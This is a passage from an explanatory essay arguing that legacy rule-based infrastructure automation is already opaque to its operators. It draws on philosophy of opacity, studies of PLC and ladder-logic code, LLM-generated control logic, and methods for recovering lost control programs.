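# Is Rule-Based Infrastructure Automation Already Opaque to Its Operators?

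## What does it mean for automation to be opaque to its operators?

Infrastructure automation is the equipment that runs power grids, pipelines, waterworks and railways without a person deciding each step. Most of it follows explicit rules that engineers wrote, in many cases decades ago. A rule might start a pump at one water level and stop it at another, or open a breaker above a certain current. Here, legacy automation means control, protection and alarm systems that follow such rules. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from a training algorithm, which fits it to recorded data or adjusts it through trial and error. The controller is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers.

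Engineers and government agencies often object that learned controllers are opaque, meaning that nobody can see why they act as they do. The objection assumes that the people who run legacy automation can see why it acts as it does.

### The equipment

The basic unit of all this equipment is the control loop. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a response, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a breaker) carries the response out. The controller is very often a PLC, or programmable logic controller. This is an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, then starts again, many times a second. Many engineers program PLCs in ladder logic, a graphical language that imitates electrical relay diagrams. Each line of a ladder program is a rung, with conditions on the left and a result on the right.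 Here is a simple one that refills a water tank:

```
|  TANK_LOW      +------------------+      PUMP  |
|----] [---------|  on-delay timer  |------( )---|
|                |  20 seconds      |            |
|                +------------------+            |
```

TANK_LOW is a float switch that closes when the water falls below a mark. Closing it starts the timer. If the switch stays closed for 20 seconds, the timer's output turns on and the pump runs. If the switch opens at any point, the timer resets to zero and the pump stops if it is running. Anyone who reads ladder logic can understand this within half a minute.

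The tank may be a long way from the nearest employee. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system gathers measurements from remote sites, shows them on screens in a control centre and sends the operators' commands back. The readings on the screen are always slightly old. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre polls its field devices. With 60 seconds between polls, the pump's timer can start and finish between two updates. The operator then sees an idle pump and a tank that is not yet low. A minute later the screen shows the pump running, with no sign of the delay in between.

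An alarm processor is the part of the control-centre software that checks incoming values against limits and shows the operator a message when a value crosses one. A protection relay is a device in the field that measures current and voltage on a power line or transformer and trips a breaker when the readings match a fault. Such devices mostly have local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre, as NIST notes, so the operator tends to learn of a trip afterwards.

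A learned controller could replace the rung above. It might set the pump speed based on the tank level, forecast demand and the electricity price. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies the same idea to a group of industrial air compressors, using a controller that learns by trial and error in simulation.

### Who knows what

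Several people each know part of how the tank works. The operator, who runs the system in real time, sees what the screens show and can usually change targets. The maintenance engineer can open the PLC program from an engineering workstation. The vendor knows the PLC's internal software and any part of the program that the vendor has locked. The regulator mostly sees documents, such as standards, test reports and filed settings. On an ordinary day none of them needs what the others know. But support usually comes from a single vendor, and according to NIST the equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, so the engineer who chose the 20 seconds may retire before it is replaced.

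Dividing up work can by itself make a process opaque to the people carrying it out. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, cites Charles Babbage's account of how Gaspard de Prony produced mathematical tables during the French Revolution. De Prony split the arithmetic among many human computers, each of whom needed to understand only one step. The whole process was opaque to them, but not to the mathematician at the top, who could in principle check every step. A water utility divides its knowledge in a similar way, but it is much less clear that anyone there could check the whole process.

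### The charge needs a baseline

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued with eight other national agencies, lists "lack of explainability" among the risks of AI systems, including learned controllers. If people cannot easily understand how a model reaches its decisions, they will have trouble diagnosing errors, correcting them and auditing the system, and recovery from a failure will take longer. The agencies advise operators to keep a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control.

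Researchers who build learned controllers mostly accept that these controllers are opaque. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) is motivated by the concern that a black-box controller is hard to trust when one action may set off cascading failures or be hard to justify afterwards. It proposes converting the trained network into compact decision trees, which helps only if people can read the trees. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, also criticizes black-box decisions, and the compressor researchers cite them as one reason industry has adopted few learned controllers.

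Words like "hard" and "difficult" imply a comparison, usually with rule-based control. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) makes this comparison in passing when it notes that even a learned controller that performs well can lose operators' acceptance if its operating patterns differ from "a well-known rule-based baseline". This conflates familiarity with understanding, since an operator may have seen a pump start many times without knowing what triggers it.

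The assumption that rules are easy to understand is also widespread outside engineering. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) reports that researchers recognise a small set of models as interpretable, namely decision trees, rules and linear models. Zachary Lipton had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that none of these is inherently interpretable, and that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

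The argument against learned controllers has three premises: learned controllers are opaque to the people responsible for them, opacity is dangerous in infrastructure, and the automation these controllers would replace is less opaque to those same people. Without the third premise, the argument gives no reason to prefer the old equipment. Learned controllers would be no safer if that premise were false, but the case for keeping legacy automation would have to rest on something else, such as its service record. The agencies' advice to keep a conventional fallback may well rest on that record already.

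### Opaque to a person, at a time

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time exactly when the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Much of the later literature starts from this definition. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. For a control system, we can take them to be whatever matters for explaining or predicting what the system does.

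This makes opacity a relation between a system and a particular person. The tank rung is transparent to its programmer when they write it, but opaque to an operator who sees a low tank and an idle pump and has never heard of the delay. Ten years later it may be opaque to the programmer too. Greif adds in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people differ in their interests as well as their knowledge, so they may disagree about which elements are relevant. The operator wants to know whether the pump is about to start, while the engineer wants to know whether it is safe to shorten the timer.

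Taken literally, the definition makes a system opaque if even one element is missing. By that standard, every control room is full of opaque equipment, and legacy automation is trivially opaque. It is more useful to ask which element is missing, who lacks it, and whether that person could get it in time to act.

Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of people to follow. The charge against learned controllers looks much stronger under this definition, since a large neural network is a plausible candidate for essential opacity. The tank rung plainly is not, because an operator could learn it in an afternoon.

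How sharply essential opacity differs from other opacity depends on what counts as impossible to understand. For Greif, opacity is essential to the extent that a person has no realistic means of overcoming the constraints of their actual situation. On that reading, a utility whose vendor has closed and whose program survives only as compiled code might be no better able to understand its system than the owner of a neural network. Humphreys's wording, "given the nature of X", refers to the limits of human minds and would distinguish the two cases.

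### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a pump vendor locks the PLC program so that the utility's staff cannot open it. The second is lack of technical skill, as when the operator can open the program but never learned to read ladder logic. The third is the scale and workings of machine learning. In a passage quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Burrell describes this as a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". No single rung of ladder logic has that problem. Secrecy and lack of skill can affect any software, so only the mismatch could set learned controllers apart, and the philosophers Florian Boge and Anders Søgaard disagree about whether training creates a new kind of opacity.

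Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, deliberately leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and studies the opacity that troubles skilled people. This limits what the analysis can show about control rooms, where an operator's ignorance of a pump timer usually comes from the very sources that Creel leaves out. It is still the best available account of what an expert with full access can fail to know. Creel separates three levels, which look like this for the tank:

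- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm: the pump starts once the level has been low for 20 seconds.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm: which rungs set TANK_LOW and PUMP, and in what order the PLC executes them. On many PLCs, a later rung that also sets PUMP will override this one.
- Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, with its actual hardware and data: at ten past three last Tuesday the float had jammed, and the timer never started.

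A person can have any one of these without the others, and even handwritten programs can be opaque at every level. Large climate models accumulate kludges, local fixes that work but have no principled justification, until even their developers cannot state the algorithm the whole program follows. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, found coding errors in standard cosmology software only by comparing the results of two packages. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

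These scientific programs are much larger than a typical pump controller, so they show only that written code can become opaque to experts. By contrast, someone who has a neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and its inputs can trace the arithmetic from input to output, at least in a small network, so the network has a good deal of structural transparency. In Creel's analysis, it lacks functional transparency, because the trace does not explain why these numbers produce the right answer or how much each part contributed.

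### Existence, rule and state

Creel's scientists at least know which program they are running, but an operator may not. For control rooms, it is therefore more practical to classify opacity by what the operator doesn't know: that a function exists, what rule it follows, or what state it is in now.

An operator who does not know that the tank has a timer could see a low tank and an idle pump on the screen, conclude that the pump has failed, and send out a repair crew for nothing. A manual might explain the delay on page 200, but the operator has no reason to look for it.

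A second operator knows there is a delay but not how it works. On a windy day, waves open and close the float switch every few seconds. This keeps resetting the timer, so the pump stays off while the tank slowly drains. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted this, but the second operator keeps waiting for the pump to start.

A third operator knows the rule, but the screen shows neither the timer's count nor the position of the switch. A pump that will start in five seconds looks the same as one that will never start because the float has jammed. Everyone in a control room can be unaware of a system's state in this way. Before the blackout of August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working and the operators did not know it.

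The remedies differ too. Operators can learn that a function exists through disclosure and training, learn its rule from documentation, and see its state on a better display. The advice from CISA and its partners on artificial intelligence covers all three. The agencies recommend that operators take an inventory of AI components and demand explicit details of AI features from vendors, some of whom now ship devices with AI built in. They also recommend logging and monitoring each component's inputs and outputs, which would show its state. They point to tools for explaining models as a way to understand the rule, but call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for industrial control. A learned pump controller therefore need not be any more hidden than the timer, and its current inputs and outputs can go on the same screen. If it is more opaque than the timer, that is because its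 rule is harder to understand.

### Knowing the rule without the reason

Even an operator who knows about the timer, its rule and its current count may not know why the delay is 20 seconds. The designer may have wanted to ignore waves, or may have given each tank in the district a different delay so that the pumps do not all start at once after a power cut. The rung looks identical in both cases. Shortening the timer to 5 seconds would at worst cause some needless starts if the delay was meant to ignore waves, but it could overload the supply after a power cut if the delay was meant to stagger the pumps. The rationale for a rule, threshold or timer is the reason it was set the way it was, and programmers can record it in ladder logic only in optional comments.

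The same gap appears in the commonest formula in industrial control, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the target and the measurement, $u$ is the signal to the valve or motor, and the three constants $K$ are numbers that an engineer tunes on site. The formula is in textbooks, and an engineer can read the constants in the controller, but their effect depends on the plant. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* explains that a loop tuned at high water or steam flow may respond too slowly when the flow drops, and a loop tuned at low flow may become unstable when the flow rises. An engineer who inherits the constants therefore knows the exact rule, but doesn't know where it stops being safe unless the previous engineer recorded the conditions during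 tuning.

Documentation may not be enough to close this gap. Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a case in which one group wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and a second group tried to extend it. The second group was highly motivated and had the full program text and additional documentation. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The first group spotted the problems instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. This is a single case, and a compiler contains far more design than a pump rung, so it is little evidence about small PLC programs, but it is more worrying for large ones.

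Naur called the original group's understanding of a program its "theory" and held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. People notice that it is dead only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. At a waterworks, that could be many years after the last person who understood the timer has left.

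## How does control logic become unreadable to the people who run it?

Naur's second group of programmers had the full text of the compiler and its documentation, but an engineer who inherits a PLC may have neither the full program nor its documentation. A control program can lose its names, comments and source files and still run the pumps. Even a complete program is harder to follow than the single rung in the tank example.

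### Why reading one rung is not enough

In each pass through its cycle, called a scan, a PLC executes the rungs from top to bottom and only then sets its outputs. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the automation supplier ABB, gives 100 to 1,000 milliseconds as an example of the time between scans, though many PLCs are much faster. The PLC's memory keeps its contents between scans, so a rung can respond to something that another rung wrote last week.

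Suppose the water utility wants to stop the pump from running dry. An engineer adds a condition to the pump rung and writes a second rung much further down. (The 20-second delay is left out here for simplicity.)

```
Rung 12
|  TANK_LOW    DRY_TRIP                     PUMP     |
|----] [---------]/[------------------------( )------|

Rung 340
|  PUMP        FLOW_OK    +------------+    DRY_TRIP |
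|----] [---------]/[------| 10 seconds |------(S)----|
|                         +------------+             |
```

The contact with a slash passes when its variable is off. FLOW_OK is a switch that closes when water moves through the outlet pipe. The coil marked S is a latch, which turns DRY_TRIP on and keeps it on until another rung resets it, even after the conditions to its left have ended.

Now the tank runs low while somebody has left the valve on the pump's supply pipe closed. These are the values at the end of each scan:

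| Moment | TANK_LOW | FLOW_OK | DRY_TRIP | PUMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank runs low | on | off | off | on |
| 10 seconds later | on | off | on | on |
| Next scan | on | off | on | off |
| Next morning, valve open again | on | off | on | off |

In the second row, the pump is still on because the PLC executed rung 12 before rung 340 set the latch. More importantly, the sensor readings in the first and last rows are identical, but the pump is running in only one of them. Someone who reads only rung 12 will learn that DRY_TRIP is holding the pump off, but not why. Rung 340 shows the cause, but that cause is gone by morning, and neither rung contains the reset.

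Ladder logic does little to keep such links local. Fronchetti, Ritschel and colleagues point out in *Language Impact on Productivity for Industrial End Users* that its registers are global, so any rung can read or overwrite them, and editing one rung may change the behaviour of rungs both above and below it. Salkie, a contractor who maintains old controllers, warns in a set of notes titled *Legacy Industrial Control Systems* (2017) that some communication protocols let another machine write anything in a PLC's data memory. Another machine could therefore turn on DRY_TRIP even if no rung in the program had set it.

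With only two rungs, this is fairly easy to work out, and programming software can usually list every place where DRY_TRIP appears. It gets harder as the program grows. According to Koziolek and colleagues, the logic for a large plant can contain thousands of diagrams and hundreds of thousands of function blocks (ready-made pieces of control code).

### How a readable program decays

Control logic can become hard to read before anyone switches the equipment on. Fischer (2022), in *Quality Assessment Procedure for IEC 61131-3-based Control Software*, a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the most common way to reuse control software is still "copy, paste and modify". A developer takes the program from an earlier customer's plant, removes what the new plant lacks and edits the rest. For example, if the earlier waterworks had two pumps and the new one has one,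 some rungs for the second pump may stay in by mistake. A later reader has to work out whether those rungs do nothing or matter only in some rare emergency.

The next loss is names and comments. These sit in a project file on the engineer's computer, and many older PLCs receive only the instructions. If the project file disappears, an engineer can often read the program back from the controller, but as Salkie notes, the result may be the raw program with no supporting documentation. The two rungs might then look like this:

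```
Rung 12
|  I0.3        M14.2                        Q0.1     |
|----] [---------]/[------------------------( )------|

Rung 340
|  Q0.1        I0.4       +------------+    M14.2    |
|----] [---------]/[------|    10 s    |------(S)----|
|                         +------------+             |
```

A PLC runs the same program whether or not the names and comments that explain it survive. Without them, an engineer can still identify input I0.3 and output Q0.1 by following their wires to the float switch and the pump. M14.2 is a location in memory with no wire to follow, so the engineer has to work out its meaning from the rungs that use it. There are methods for recovering the meaning of undocumented logic, but they take time on a program with several hundred such locations.

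Wrong names can be worse than missing ones. At a large data centre, Salkie found that each fuel tank for the emergency generators had three names: one for the network, one for the tank and one for its generator. Ten years earlier, somebody compiling the alarm list had put the generator names in reverse order, so every tank's alarms went out under the name of a different tank. Staff discovered the mistake only when they tried to clear an alarm that was really coming from another room.

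A surviving project file may also be out of date. Many PLCs let an engineer edit the program while it runs. Someone called out at night because the pump keeps tripping might raise the 10 seconds to 30 from a laptop and never copy the change to the file in the office. The file then no longer matches the running program. Salkie advises owners of old systems to check for this, but not every PLC allows the comparison, and some report that the two versions differ without showing where. It is unclear how often this happens. Salkie also says that engineers program the overwhelming majority of systems at installation and rarely touch them again, which would make unrecorded changes less common than lost files.

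Vendors and machine builders can lock parts of a program with a password, so the plant's engineer can see a block's inputs and outputs but not its logic. In Salkie's experience, the passwords on many older PLCs are easy to defeat. A discontinued programming tool may be the bigger obstacle. One food manufacturer had a packaging machine that was about ten years old. The vendor no longer supported the machine's free programming software, and the drivers worked only on Windows XP. The modern replacement cost over $2,800 per computer and the company wanted two, so Salkie was asked to build a Windows XP laptop instead.

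Even inspecting an old controller can be risky, because some PLCs keep their program in battery-backed memory. If the battery has failed, switching off the power can erase the program.

A company that makes and repairs aircraft components suffered several of these losses at once. It used a one-of-a-kind control panel from 1997 every day, but by 2017 it no longer had the backups, cables and programming tools that came with it. One employee remembered enough to find Salkie's previous employer in a telephone directory. Salkie had last worked on the panel in March 2000 but still had an archived copy of the programs. The newer Windows tools reported false differences between the archive and the running programs, and only the old MS-DOS tools compared them correctly. If Salkie had retired or cleared out the archive, the company would have had a working panel but no source.

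These cases are one contractor's recollections, and people call a contractor when something has gone wrong. They are evidence that each kind of loss happens, but not of how often. Salkie also says that it is common to see controllers installed thirty or forty years ago, well beyond the 10 to 15 years that NIST gives as typical, and that backups are rare. Both claims are a practitioner's impressions and have no survey or count behind them.

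### What researchers found in industrial code

Researchers have measured the programs themselves more carefully. Fischer studied control software from four German companies that build machines and industrial plants. Fischer mainly wanted to make code easier to reuse, which required finding out what the code did and why. The developers were available to answer questions.

The first company builds plants for the woodworking industry. Fischer examined five programs for an automated warehouse in which particle boards cool and harden, each with about 130 to 180 program units (separately named blocks of code). A single developer had written them by copying and adapting earlier projects, and relied on memory to choose which one to copy. The documentation included functional descriptions, comments and a company-wide numbering system for equipment, but nobody had written down in detail how a change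 in the warehouse's layout should change the code. The company saw its dependence on one person as a significant risk and decided to train a second developer.

The second company's programs were much smaller, with 33 to 51 units each, but still hard to follow. Seven of them controlled conveyors for stacks of corrugated cardboard. Fischer first used software to map which units call each other and which exchange data. This was not enough because the units communicated mostly through flag variables, global bits like DRY_TRIP, whose reads and writes are hard to trace. Fischer then read the code by hand, spent a week at the company and repeatedly consulted its developers. Units that did the same job had different names and numbers in different projects. Some projects contained dead code that made parts of the program look connected when they were not. The code for one conveyor depended heavily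 on which conveyors stood before and after it, and the reasons for many of the variations were undocumented.

Better development practice helps, but developers may not keep to it under pressure. Fischer looked at two programs, with 225 and 363 units, from the third company, a supplier to the car industry. The company starts each project from a template with reusable modules and written guidelines, but its developers depart from the template under time pressure and to meet customers' requirements. The company reported that this makes the software harder to understand and faults harder to find. The fourth company had a mature programming standard and kept training projects to teach it to new developers, which is a sensible answer to Naur's problem.

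Counting lines or branches would not have separated the readable programs from the unreadable ones. In one program from the third company, the units that control hardware scored far higher on a combined measure of complexity than the units that mainly call other units. Fischer concludes that no single complexity threshold can work, because some jobs need complicated code.

Four manufacturers are a small sample, and their developers are not the people who run waterworks. A utility has an easier task in one respect, because it has to understand only the program it bought, not how that program differs from six others. But it has less to consult than Fischer did, since it lacks the other six programs, the guidelines and usually the developer.

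Another study from Munich gives a rough idea of how much information about a program is lost with its names. In *Towards automatic generation of functionality semantics to improve PLC software modularization*, Wilch, Fischer and colleagues trained software to sort 2,544 program units by purpose, such as controlling a sensor or passing on fault messages. The units came from eight industrial projects by three manufacturers. One version of the software used names and comments, and the other used measurements of the code, such as its size and how many other units it called. On average across eleven categories, the version with names found 91% of the units that belonged in a category, and 92% of its assignments were right. The version without names found 66% of the units, and 45% of its assignments were right.

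This probably overstates the loss for a human reader, since the second version was given only summary numbers, while an engineer can read the instructions. The three manufacturers also follow written naming rules, so their names are likely better than most. Still, names and comments are the quickest guide to what a block is for, and a program read back from a controller may lack them.

### Can engineers read ladder logic?

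All this assumes the reader knows the language. Fronchetti and colleagues tested that assumption on 175 employees of a multinational engineering company, 123 of them engineers. Participants watched a video of just over four minutes about PLCs and ladder logic, then answered ten multiple-choice questions on programs of one or two rungs. In five they picked the diagram that solved a simple automation problem, and in the other five they worked out when a given diagram would turn its output on.

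The average score was 8.5 out of 10, although only 66 participants had ever used ladder logic. This suggests that most technical employees can follow a very small program after a few minutes of instruction, getting about one question in seven wrong. The researchers report that nearly 70% failed, but they apply a harsh standard that only the 52 people who got everything right could pass. They also argue that nobody could program a realistic system with that error rate. This is true of writing a program, but someone trying to find out why a pump has stopped can also check their reading of the program against the plant.

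Negation caused the most trouble. Participants averaged 81% on questions with a slashed contact, like the one for DRY_TRIP in rung 12, and 93% on the others. They did only slightly worse with two rungs than with one (82% against 87%), and the researchers call the effect size negligible. The test therefore gives little evidence that interacting rungs confuse people, although none of its programs was long enough to test this properly. The evidence comes instead from the participants' comments. Of the 79 that expressed an opinion about ladder logic, 27 called it unsuitable for large or complex projects, and one described it as "too difficult to follow for logic functions that interact between each other". Another 23 called it easy to use and understand, usually adding that this held for simple programs.

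### Logic written by a language model

The newest kind of unfamiliar control code is generated from written requirements by large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. ABB's Spec2Control starts from a control narrative, a prose document in which the plant's designers describe how each section should behave. Koziolek and colleagues quote one that allows acid to flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full.

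The system splits the narrative into sections. For each section, the language model selects function blocks from a library, identifies the control strategy, connects the blocks and fills in alarm limits and interlocks (rules that stop one device because of the state of another). Conventional software then arranges the result as a function block diagram, a graphical PLC language in which lines carry signals between blocks. A control engineer supervises the process and can correct the diagram before anyone loads it into a controller.

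The ABB team tested this with GPT-5 on ten narratives with 65 sections, covering plants such as a refinery, a steelworks and a wastewater works, and compared the results with reference diagrams that experts had reviewed. The model chose the right control strategy every time, made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. In the other five cases it missed a value or invented one. Customers' documents are confidential, so the team used narratives that a language model had generated and control engineers had checked. The team did not run the diagrams against a simulated plant. It also did not score the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks, because there are many valid ways to write this "glue logic", which makes up most of rungs 12 and 340.

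The team estimates that Spec2Control saves 94 to 96% of the labour, based on 5 minutes of corrections per section compared with 86 to 128 minutes to build the diagram by hand. Neither figure includes checking that the logic does what it should, which takes an estimated 43 minutes for the median section. Adding that time to both reduces the saving to about 63 to 72%. All of these times are estimates, and the team derived the manual times by multiplying the checking time by two or three.

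Language models can also change existing programs, which may matter more for old plants. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, on routines for ABB robots. It was over 99% accurate at changing the values in a movement command, but only 77 to 84% at reversing a whole movement. Newer models would probably do better, though they have less code to learn from because companies keep most code in such languages private.

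If its specification survives, generated logic is easier to understand than a nameless program read back from a controller. The blocks have names and come from a tested library, and an engineer can compare the diagram sentence by sentence with the narrative that specifies it. The difficulty lies in whatever the narrative leaves out. Koziolek and colleagues acknowledge that real narratives may be inexact, inconsistent and incomplete. In their tests, the model added necessary blocks that the text did not mention, as a control engineer would have done. But where the test library could not easily express a safety feature, the model sometimes devised its own logic or omitted the feature.

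A human programmer fills the same gaps, but for some years colleagues can ask that person to explain the choices. With generated code, only the engineer who reviewed it might have what Naur called the theory of the program. The ABB study did not test whether a 43-minute review is enough to acquire that theory. The reasons may also be missing from the narrative. The reactor example includes the statement that its limits ensure safe operation, but no reason for setting the upper one at 90% rather than 85%. A handwritten program based on the same text would also lack that reason.

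The specification also helps only while it matches the running program. If a technician raises the limit to 95% at the plant and nobody updates the narrative, the generated program is no better documented than a handwritten one. Regenerating the program from the narrative would restore the old limit and perhaps change the glue logic, which the ABB team saw vary slightly between runs.

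## Can lost control logic be recovered?

A utility that has lost the documents for a control program still has the controller, the wiring and the pumps, and usually a few people who have worked with them for years. Engineers can often use these to reverse engineer the program, that is, to work out what it does. If they succeed, the program was opaque only until someone did this work. That is a much weaker kind of opacity than critics attribute to neural networks, but it is still a problem for an operator who needs an answer immediately.

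### Working it out by hand

To recover lost logic, an engineer first copies the program from the controller to a laptop, which PLC engineers call uploading. In Automation World's *The Journey of Reviving an Un-Commented Code* (2021), the engineer Nick Bozzelli describes an uploaded program that had hundreds of rungs but no routine names, variable names or comments. The customer wanted to replace an old Allen-Bradley PLC and had no other copy of the program.

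The next step is to list the inputs and outputs and label them from the electrical drawings. For the tank, the drawings might show I0.3 as the float switch, I0.4 as the flow switch and Q0.1 as the pump. But drawings go out of date too, so someone has to check them against the actual wiring. Plant Engineering's *Migrating legacy PLC programs to modern PLC hardware* describes technicians working from old drawings and dog-eared printouts of the original code. In a Siemens case study on replacing the controls at a DuPont plant, the project team walked through the site with the electrical contractor and found existing mistakes in the wiring and labels.

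The engineer then traces each output back to its causes. In the nameless version of the tank program, only rung 12 writes to the pump output Q0.1, and it depends on I0.3 and M14.2. The engineer has already identified I0.3 from the drawings, but M14.2 has no wire, so the engineer searches for every rung that writes to it and finds two. Rung 340 sets it when the pump has run for 10 seconds with the flow switch off. If rung 512 resets it when somebody presses a button in the pump house, M14.2 must protect the pump from running dry, and the engineer can name it DRY_TRIP.

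This is slow in a program with thousands of rungs. Ghosh, Qin and colleagues (2017) note in *An Output Instruction Based PLC Source Code Transformation Approach* that a programmer working by hand has to examine the whole program for one output, then search it again for each condition that does not come directly from a sensor. Their software regroups the code so that the conditions for each output appear beneath it. This saves much of the searching, but the engineer still has to work out what M14.2 means.

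Operator screens can supply some of the missing names, since the software behind them links each displayed value to a PLC address. Bozzelli also found a similar system at the same site with a newer, fully labelled program. About 60% of the old code matched it, and names from the operator screens helped with much of the rest.

Staff may know things that no file contains. In Automation Primer's *Ladder Logic 303*, an engineer describes adding equipment to a running factory. Most of the program had comments, but the part that measured flow had none. Long-serving employees explained that some of the original equipment had not worked properly and that technicians had come back to change the program. After labelling the code, the engineer found that it handled seven flow meters in at least four different ways. It ignored the digital pulses from most of them and generated artificial pulses from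 a separate analogue signal.

Before the new program takes over, engineers can test it offline by connecting it to simulated inputs and outputs. The DuPont team did a full offline test, and the switchover then took the planned three and a half days. Finally, engineers document the program. The engineer in the Automation Primer case dated and initialed every new label so that later readers would not mistake it for the original programmer's, and left a comment explaining the strange flow calculation.

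These accounts come from people whose projects worked, and one is a vendor's publicity. They show that manual recovery is possible, but not how often it fails. The plants they describe also had a good deal left to work from, such as a labelled sister system or employees who remembered the repair.

### From the compiled program

Bozzelli's upload produced ladder logic, but some controllers store only compiled machine code, which the programming software cannot turn back into rungs. Keliris and Maniatakos (2019), in *ICSREF*, automated part of the analysis of such code for CODESYS, a programming system that many PLC manufacturers use. They conservatively estimated that at least a fifth of the world's PLCs relied on CODESYS.

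ICSREF first splits the compiled file into subroutines. This is easier than with ordinary software, because PLC compilers do little to optimise the code, and every subroutine starts and ends with the same instructions. The tool then works out which subroutines call which others and reconstructs the control-flow graph, a map of the possible paths through the program. It identifies the instructions that read a sensor or write to an actuator by their memory addresses. Finally, it compares each subroutine with a database of 1,704 known library functions. If it finds a PID block, it can also read the settings that the program passes to the block.

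The recovered control-flow graph matched the source code in every case the researchers checked. These included 1,704 very simple programs they had generated, each calling one library function. They also analysed 266 programs, mostly real ones from public repositories, and closely checked one from each author. The analysis took an average of 58 seconds per program.

ICSREF recovers the structure of a program very well, but an engineer also needs to know the program's purpose. The tool identifies standard PID blocks by name, but it gives only a number to a subroutine that the plant's own programmer wrote, so the engineer would still have to discover that the subroutine protects a pump. It can also recover the three PID constants, but not the water flow at which somebody tuned them.

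Later work suggests that a program's purpose is much harder to recover automatically. *PLC-BinX* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,431 compiled programs for four PLC platforms. The software identified the platform every time. When it sorted the programs into 22 categories by function, such as date and time calculations or control of heating equipment, it chose the right category only about 49% of the time. An earlier method that used the raw bytes was right 12% of the time. An engineer with drawings and a view of the plant should do better than either, since the software had only the code.

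Sometimes the source survives, but in a folder with hundreds of other files and no record of which one is running. *PLC-Bin2Src* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, matched compiled programs to source files and ranked the correct file first in 96% of cases. A tool like this might have helped Salkie check the archived programs against the aircraft company's controllers, but it cannot help an owner whose source is gone.

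### From a record of what the controller did

Engineers can also try to infer a controller's logic from its behaviour. Many plants log their controllers' inputs and outputs in a data archive called a historian. If the log shows a pump starting 20 seconds after every low-level signal, an engineer can guess the rule without reading the program.

Control logic is hard to recover from a log because more than one rule may fit the log. Chivilikhin, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic State Machine Reconstruction from Legacy Programmable Logic Controller*, connected a second PLC to the inputs and outputs of an old one on a laboratory rig and recorded both. Their software then searched for the smallest state machine (a set of states with rules for moving between them) that would reproduce the recording. Because the two PLCs ran out of step, the recording contained errors, and different ways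 of correcting them produced different state machines. The researchers had to list the candidates and use outside evidence to choose between them. For inputs that never appeared in the recording, the software made the machine stay in its current state, which is a reasonable default but still a guess.

*Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) gave the task to a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Each recording covered 4,000 scans of 100 milliseconds, or just under seven minutes. The software condenses a recording into a summary that lists the variables, shows a sample of the moments when an output changed, and includes hints such as a constant delay between an input and an output, which suggests a timer. Claude uses the summary to write a program in Structured Text, a textual PLC language, without seeing the original program. The software then runs Claude's program on the recorded inputs and compares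 its outputs with the recorded ones, scan by scan. If they differ, the software shows Claude where, and Claude can revise the program. The software makes at most three of these checks in total.

The main test used 47 small programs from two public collections, including an alarm, a pulse generator, a traffic light and a number of interlocks. In 43 cases the recovered program reproduced the recording exactly. Chang and Khan then tried two kinds of input that Claude had not seen. The held-out inputs were random, like those in the recording, but in a different sequence. The probing inputs aimed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter reaching its maximum. For comparison, the researchers also used automata learning, an older technique that builds a state machine directly from the recording. These are the average shares of scans on which every output was correct:

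| Inputs | Language model | Automata learning |
|---|---|---|
| The recording itself | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Held-out inputs | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Probing inputs | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The automata learner did as well as Claude on the recording but had mostly memorised it. It has no built-in way to measure elapsed time, so it represents a 3-second timer as 30 states, one for each scan. Its model of one program had 5,512 states. Claude could write the same behaviour as a single 3-second timer, which also works on new inputs and which an engineer can read. The comparison is a little unfair to automata learning, because Chang and Khan used a textbook algorithm rather than one designed for timers.

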